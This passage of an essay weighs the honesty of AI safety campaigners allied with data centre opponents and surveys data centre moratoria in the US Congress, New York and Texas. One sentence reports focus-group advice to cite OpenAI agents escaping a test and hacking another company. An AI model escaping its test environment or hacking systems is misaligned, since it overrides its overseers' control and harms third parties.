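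Masley wants to talk to people who believe the false water statistics as friends who are wrong about one question, rather than shun them. To his knowledge, no AI safety group promotes the figures, and nobody senior in effective altruism has asked him to stop correcting them. That is only weak evidence, since anyone who wanted to spread a convenient falsehood probably wouldn't tell him.

His corrections have reached a large audience. The page for *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment podcast, calls Masley the most influential debunker of data centre myths. *A deep-dive on data centers* (Faster, Please!) notes that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supports him. The funding does not affect his arithmetic, but campaigners who distrust effective altruism will notice it.

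### The case for allying first

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* takes nearly the opposite view of the people Masley is correcting. In this 2026 LessWrong post, a founder of technology companies argues that only an organised public can protect safety laws from industry lobbying, and that the people fighting data centres are the best organised part of that public. "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones," the founder writes. The founder does not recommend false claims and wants the public to be well informed, but repeats residents' fears about drained water without asking how far they are justified.

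Another argument is that correcting such claims achieves little. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* cites polling in which 75 per cent of Americans opposed data centres near them, and argues that facts about costs and benefits shift opinion by only a few per cent because they do not address people's real objection. Commenters on one of Masley's posts suggested that this objection might be distrust of large technology companies, a feeling of being exploited, or the non-disclosure agreements that developers ask farmers and local officials to sign. Masley, however, thinks people mostly mean what they say about water and bills.

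The case against repeating a false water figure depends little on whether opponents of data centres are motivated by distrust or by the figure itself. If they are motivated by distrust, a safety researcher can tell them the figure is wrong without losing their support. If they are motivated by the figure, companies will make sure they learn it is wrong, and the alliance will weaken.

### Six ways to treat an ally's claim

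Almost everyone accepts that it is wrong to lie, which means stating something one believes to be false so that others will believe it. Many people also accept a broader norm against deceiving others by any means, including with true statements. The table applies both norms to a safety researcher whose allies exaggerate a data centre's water use.

| What the researcher does | Example | Do the norms forbid it? |
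|---|---|---|
| Asserts a claim they think false | "This data centre will use a thousand times as much water as the town." | Yes, both do |
| Shares a true but misleading claim | "AI could withdraw 1.7 trillion gallons of water a year by 2027." | The norm against deceiving does, if listeners will think the water is gone for good |
| Stays silent about the claim | "I'm here to talk about superintelligence." | Usually not |
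| Gives a different reason | "I want this project stopped too, but because of what the company might train there." | No |
| Corrects the ally in public | "That water figure is a thousand times too high, though I'm still against the project." | No, and they seldom require it |
| Funds or marches beside the ally | "We'll pay for the coaches, and each group can write its own placards." | Not in itself |

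Silence and association are the difficult cases. Silence becomes deceptive when people will take it for agreement, for instance if a resident asks the researcher, as a scientist, whether the figure is right. Paying to print the false figure is close to asserting it, whereas paying for coaches is not. A speaker at the London march in February handled association well, according to Transformer's account, by telling the crowd that the groups did not agree on everything and had different concerns, but had all concluded that AI should slow down.

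The table leaves out motive, which concerned Barnett when he said that helping the artists for the sake of delay might be "mildly dishonest". A researcher who talks only about water can mislead residents about the reason for coming, even if every statement is accurate. Miller's talk at the National Conservatism Conference raised a similar question about sincerity, although he said openly that he feared extinction.

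### How strict to be

Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author called Gabe argued for a stricter standard on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023. They said that hiding one's beliefs in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the intention. They were criticising people in AI safety who privately wanted to halt progress towards AGI but publicly backed milder policies. They thought this concealment made people who openly wanted a halt look extreme, taught colleagues and newcomers that tactical speech was normal, and left allies unable to tell who agreed with them.

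Under their standard, a safety researcher could leave some water statistics uncorrected but could not let residents believe that water was the researcher's own concern. PauseAI's rule against tactical self-censorship has a similar effect.

Several readers of the essay thought it went too far. One said that hiding a belief may be misleading but is not lying in the ordinary sense. The same reader saw nothing dishonest in campaigning for a minimum wage of $15 an hour while wanting $20, provided the campaigner does not hide that preference. An animal advocate argued that no social movement would have succeeded if its members had refused to compromise or meet people where they were. A third reader feared that the essay's standard would lead people to treat honest disagreement as secret dishonesty. These replies are persuasive about compromise over policy because, unlike repeating a bad statistic,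 backing a second-best law does not require anyone to say anything false.

A better objection to strictness is that constantly correcting allies can damage a coalition. Every coalition includes people who believe things that other members think are wrong, and the nuclear freeze campaign would have collapsed if the admirals had spent its rallies arguing with the pacifists. Constant correction can also help the AI companies, because someone who publicly corrects every exaggeration about data centres but says nothing when a company exaggerates the jobs it will create gives the public a slanted picture, even if each correction is accurate.

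Companies are also partly responsible for the bad numbers. Latitude Media reports that hardly any data centre developers, utilities or power producers report on their water risks, and Han and colleagues found that operators rarely disclose their peak demand. When residents cannot get the real figure, some will believe a wrong one. Researchers can therefore promote accuracy in a way their allies are likely to welcome by asking companies to publish their peak demand.

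This suggests correcting an ally mainly when the researcher has put their own name or money behind the claim, when somebody asks, or when a decision depends on it. For example, legislators considering a law that requires waterless cooling might not weigh the extra electricity it uses if they had heard only the exaggerated water figures. In other cases, it is usually enough for the researcher to give their own reason, perhaps correcting the ally privately afterwards. People can accept a correction without a quarrel. When a reader told Masley that he had misreported a poll about data centres, he thanked the reader and said he would edit his post.

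### Choosing the message that polls best

Critics of AI safety also make the broader charge that its campaigners will use whatever complaint works. Andrew Ng co-founded Google Brain and runs a fund that starts AI companies. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find which messages will turn people against AI. He mentions a large British study in which warnings of extinction did badly and environmental concerns did better, and he expects a flood of environmental messages as a result.

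Ng does not name the organisation, but his description fits a trial that Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* summarises the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they then were to act. Environmental harms came top with an index score of 100, while job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

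No group seems to have answered Ng directly, but the people who do this research have a defence. Social Change Lab published a proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that asked for money to test messages and promised to publish all the results openly. The LessWrong post argues that the nearer harms are real and that talking about them does not mean abandoning the larger risk. Its author expects a parent who starts by worrying about chatbots to later learn why AI systems are hard to make safe.

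Choosing which true thing to say first is ordinary persuasion, and the AI companies do it too. Ng himself does it when he blames fear, spread by oil companies, for stifling nuclear power and causing millions of deaths. High costs, accidents and poor management also did much to hold nuclear power back.

But the defence does not cover a group that falsely presents the environment as its reason for opposing a data centre. Such a group could ask itself whether it would drop its opposition if the data centre used no fresh water and ran on clean power. If it would still object, residents who care about their water ought to know that before they join. They might accept the alliance anyway, as the freeze's members did, but they would do so knowing the group's reasons.

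American campaigners have been testing messages as well. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted moment by moment to messages about AI. Engagious recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describing how OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked another company, and ending with the possibility of catastrophe. Ng would probably dislike this approach. But a campaigner who tells the whole story does reveal the fear of catastrophe, and can talk honestly about data centres by using figures for peak water demand in the town concerned.

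## Data centre moratoria: slowing AI by blocking construction

Opponents of data centres have persuaded governments to stop AI companies from building, which no other group that wants AI slowed has managed. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported in August that in most American states, at least one city or county had moved to pause new data centres. The residents behind these measures mostly worry about electricity bills, water and noise. But companies train frontier AI in data centres, so some people in AI safety see a chance to slow it without waiting for a pause on training.

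### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

On 25 March 2026 Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, announced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres across the United States. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, according to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from her office. Sanders's outright ban on superintelligence is a separate bill, which he proposed some months after the March announcement.

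The bill restricts data centre construction, but its sponsors presented it as a pause on AI. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, describes it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity". Ocasio-Cortez spoke in the same announcement about surveillance by immigration officers, sexual deepfakes and rising electricity bills.

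The sponsors' formal reasons are just as mixed. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* opens with ten alarming predictions and plans, mostly from technology executives. Six are about jobs, one is about electricity, and only one, Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will "wipe us out", is plainly about extinction. The sponsors then quote FLI's 2023 pause letter and its 2025 statement on superintelligence. They do not give water as a reason.

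The moratorium would cover any site that a company uses to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the sponsors left undefined. It would also cover sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts if they use liquid cooling or can supply 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. A rack of ordinary servers typically draws less than 10 kilowatts, while a rack of the latest AI chips can draw more than 100. Companies could not build new sites of these kinds, finish those under construction or upgrade existing ones.

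The ban has no end date. To lift it, Congress would have to pass laws that:

- require federal approval of AI products before release
- prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the companies' wealth with the public
- ensure that new data centres do not raise household bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies
- let nearby communities reject a data centre, and require union jobs at any that go ahead

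Of the conditions for resuming construction, only the approval of products has much to do with extinction. Even if researchers solved alignment, construction could not resume until Congress also found a way to protect jobs from AI, which it might never do. The moratorium that civil society groups demanded in September 2026 has the same problem.

The Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, PBS, 2026), and neither has passed it.

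### New York, Maine and Texas

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. *New York enacts one-year data center ban* (Tom's Hardware) reports that she objected because it did not exempt a project with "strong local support".

At the end of its 2026 session, New York's legislature passed a bill that would stop the state for one year from issuing environmental permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more. The bill would exempt projects already under construction, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium*. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it. Instead, on 14 July she issued an executive order that set the threshold at 50 megawatts and made New York the first state with a moratorium in force.

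Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) explains that Hochul suspended only certain permits from the state's environmental agency, so a large project that needs only local approval can go ahead. According to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), Hochul expects the pause to last about a year, but it will run until the state completes a study of the industry's effects, and the order sets no deadline for that study. Developers had asked to connect about 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid, more than a third of its usual summer peak demand.

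The legislature's stricter bill is still pending. Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, reported on 2 December that it was on its way to Hochul and that supporters had rallied to press her to sign.

A freeze was more surprising in Texas, which had courted data centres for years. On 3 August its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, told regulators to approve no more grid connections until they had audited every data centre that wanted one. Data centres accounted for about 90 per cent of 474 gigawatts of new requests, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That total is more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met, so developers will probably never build most of these projects. The directive could delay about 300 large projects but did not cover many others,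 according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026).

In September Abbott also paused environmental permits. *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), a Texas Tribune article carried by the Gilmer Mirror, describes what followed. In October campaigners found that the environmental agency was still clearing some data centre permits. In response, the agency shut down its automated filing system and accepted only paper filings. Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. Ten days later his office told the agency that the grid operator had finished gathering information, and the agency resumed issuing permits. The grid operator's full report is due on 10 December.

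Data Center Watch (2026), in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, counted bills restricting data centres in 14 state legislatures by July. DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* describes Kotek's request as a de facto moratorium. A senator in Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, has proposed a three-year halt.

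Politicians know from polls that data centres are unpopular. But the 75 per cent of Americans who opposed nearby data centres in one poll do not necessarily support a national ban, since many would be happy for a data centre to be built somewhere else. Their opposition also does not show that they want a pause on AI training.

### What a construction ban does to frontier AI

A ban on construction limits future computing capacity but not existing capacity. Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections* notes that Abbott's directive did not affect data centres already running. A company that cannot add chips can still change how it uses the ones it has.

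Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips. It uses 30,000 to train new models and 70,000 to run models for its customers, and it planned to double both numbers every year. Then the government bans new data centres.

| | Training chips | Customer service chips |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 30,000 | 70,000 |
| Plan for next year | 60,000 | 140,000 |
| Next year under the ban | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Plan for the year after | 120,000 | 280,000 |
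| The most it could train with under the ban | 100,000 | 0 |

After a year the ban has not slowed training at all, because the company moved 30,000 chips and its customers bore the whole shortage. After two years training falls behind the plan even if the company stops serving customers. In general, if a fraction *s* of the chips trains models today, and the company wants its training capacity to multiply by *g* each year, it can keep to its plan for

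*t* = ln(1/*s*) / ln(*g*)

years. Here that is about 21 months. If training used only a tenth of the chips, it would be more than three years.

In practice the company would move fewer chips, because its customers pay for the training. But if better software halved the computing needed for each answer, the company could serve all its present customers with 35,000 chips and train with the other 65,000, more than it had planned.

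A one-year pause in one state therefore probably has almost no effect on frontier models. A five-year national ban that also stopped upgrades would have a large effect, since companies could not replace old chips with better ones. It would also create an overhang like the one Barnett warned of.

Companies can also build elsewhere. AI training is the easiest work to move because no user is waiting for a response, while payment systems and video calls work better from data centres close to their users. So a local ban may send new training sites to another state and make ordinary services harder to expand.

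To stop companies from avoiding the moratorium by building abroad, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill would forbid exporting chips and servers for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Since probably no country has such laws, the bill would at first cut off the rest of the world from new American AI hardware. China would still have its own chips, though these are fewer and less advanced than American ones.

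### The dispute in AI safety

After Sanders announced the bill in a video, but before he introduced it, a LessWrong contributor who shares his fear of superintelligence argued against it. The contributor expected well-funded companies to get any freeze repealed quickly, and thought that even a full year's freeze would delay frontier AI by only months. The contributor also argued that an American moratorium would do nothing about China, and that campaigners should instead work for a verified treaty against superintelligence and talk to legislators about engineered pathogens and nuclear deterrence.

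The contributor worried most about the bill's political effect. The public associates data centres with water and energy use, so opponents could dismiss every later attempt to regulate AI as left-wing environmentalism. The contributor thought the best result would be for the bill to make a pause respectable to discuss and then fail.

Later events have answered some of these concerns. The fear of tying AI safety to one party looks weaker since Texas Governor Abbott's order, which Webb (2026), in *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold*, called a "striking reversal". The export ban, which the contributor had not seen, at least addresses the international problem, though it would not produce a treaty. Sanders did not drop the subject after the bill, and by September he was proposing a ban on superintelligence itself. It is harder to tell whether other politicians now take AI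 safety less seriously because of the association.

A LessWrong post published during Alex Bores's primary campaign in June argued for joining the moratorium campaigns. Its author did not think a moratorium was good policy but would tolerate parts of one if it strengthened the anti-AI bloc and gave safety campaigners a stake in it. The author imagined asking a relative on a county commission to add a clause to a data centre ban that would stop AI companies from releasing untested models there. The county could not enforce the clause, but the fight would get people asking what an untested model is. Even a losing ballot measure would put the question before many voters.

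One critic replied that residents and safety researchers want different things. If a county refuses a data centre, its residents have solved their problem, but the company builds in another county and the danger of superintelligence is unchanged, or may even grow if that county has weaker laws. The author answered that most people's objections are really about jobs and the power of technology billionaires, not local concerns, and that people fight data centres because a county can refuse a building but cannot do much about a chatbot.

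That plausibly explains why the campaigns took this form, but it does not make them better at slowing frontier AI. The plan also has a problem with honesty, because its author thought it was fine if most voters never noticed the clause about models, as long as it pointed in the same direction as the rest of the ban. Tegmark also hopes that a popular law will lead to a wider one, but he has said so in public. Voters who found out later that a water ordinance contained someone else's AI policy would have good reason to distrust the next ordinance.

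Supporters have a stronger case on precedent. The day after Hochul's order, Long and Webb (2026) reported in *'I wouldn't call it panic'* that AI advocates feared it would embolden Democrats across the country. Texas followed within three weeks, under a Republican, and Oregon did so later. So far, though, the precedent concerns buildings. New York is studying energy, water, air quality and noise, and Texas asked about tax breaks, power and neighbourhoods, but neither state is asking what companies train in their data centres.

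### The case against the data centres themselves

Environmentalists have their own reasons for wanting a moratorium. The AI Now Institute, which has published advice for state and local campaigners against data centres, argues that the largest companies owe their power to this infrastructure while residents face higher bills and more pollution. Bill McKibben, who wrote one of the first popular books on climate change, objects that the boom gives utilities a reason to burn more gas. He distrusted advanced AI long before the boom, arguing in *Enough* (2003) that people should not redesign their children's genes or build machines that surpass them. He would be a natural ally against superintelligence, but he also opposes much of what transhumanists want.

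A 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum makes the degrowth argument to AI safety researchers. It criticises them for studying whether an AI will follow human values but not whether the Earth can supply what AI needs. Mining companies have already dug up much of the richest ore. Between 2003 and 2013, Chile's copper mines used 46 per cent more energy to produce 30 per cent more copper, or about 12 per cent more energy per tonne. Data centres compete with wind farms and electric cars for copper and rare earths, and the essay claims that nobody has added up the combined demand.

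The author also asks whether safety measures designed for a stable world would still work if shortages were weakening the institutions that enforce them. This seems a fair question, and it does not depend on disliking technology. But because the calculation is missing, nobody knows whether data centres cause a large or small part of the strain on mines. The author calls for research, not a moratorium.

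Degrowth advocates want a different moratorium from the one safety researchers want, because proof that AI is safe would give a degrowth advocate no reason to let companies start building again.

Some people on the left want construction to continue. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers supports it because its members wire the buildings. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would require union jobs at data centres built after the moratorium, but that would not give electricians work during the moratorium. The socialist magazine *Jacobin* has published an objection to the moratorium by writers who would rather fight over who controls and profits from the technology than stop companies from building it.

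### How much useful technology the rules would stop

The federal bill supports the fear that allies' rules will restrict far more than dangerous AI, because it has no exemption for medicine or science. Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois that scientists use for cancer research and climate modelling, draws more than 30 megawatts and has liquid cooling. Under the bill, the government could not upgrade it until Congress had met every condition on the list, including the one about jobs.

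Most hospitals would be affected less directly, because they rent computing from cloud companies. If construction stops, the available capacity goes to the highest bidders. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum compared using planning rules to keep AI companies out of data centres to using them to make Elon Musk homeless. Just as limits on housing price out poor tenants first, limits on data centres would probably price out a hospital's records system before OpenAI's next training run.

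Hochul's order is much more careful. MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* lists exemptions for manufacturing, medical care, education and research, including biomedical research and Empire AI, a computing consortium for universities. The exemptions apply only to facilities that mainly serve those purposes, so they do not help a hospital that shares a commercial data centre with banks and video services. But the more than 130 data centres already in New York can operate as before, and the pause should end when the state finishes its study.

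The fear is justified for the federal bill and only partly justified for the order in force. Politicians responding to complaints about power and water wrote the narrower order, while the sponsors of the broader bill quoted Hinton on extinction and wanted to slow AI as a whole. Hochul also exempted quantum computing, which PauseAI has asked governments to consider limiting. The allies' supposed hostility to technology therefore does not explain why the bill is broader.
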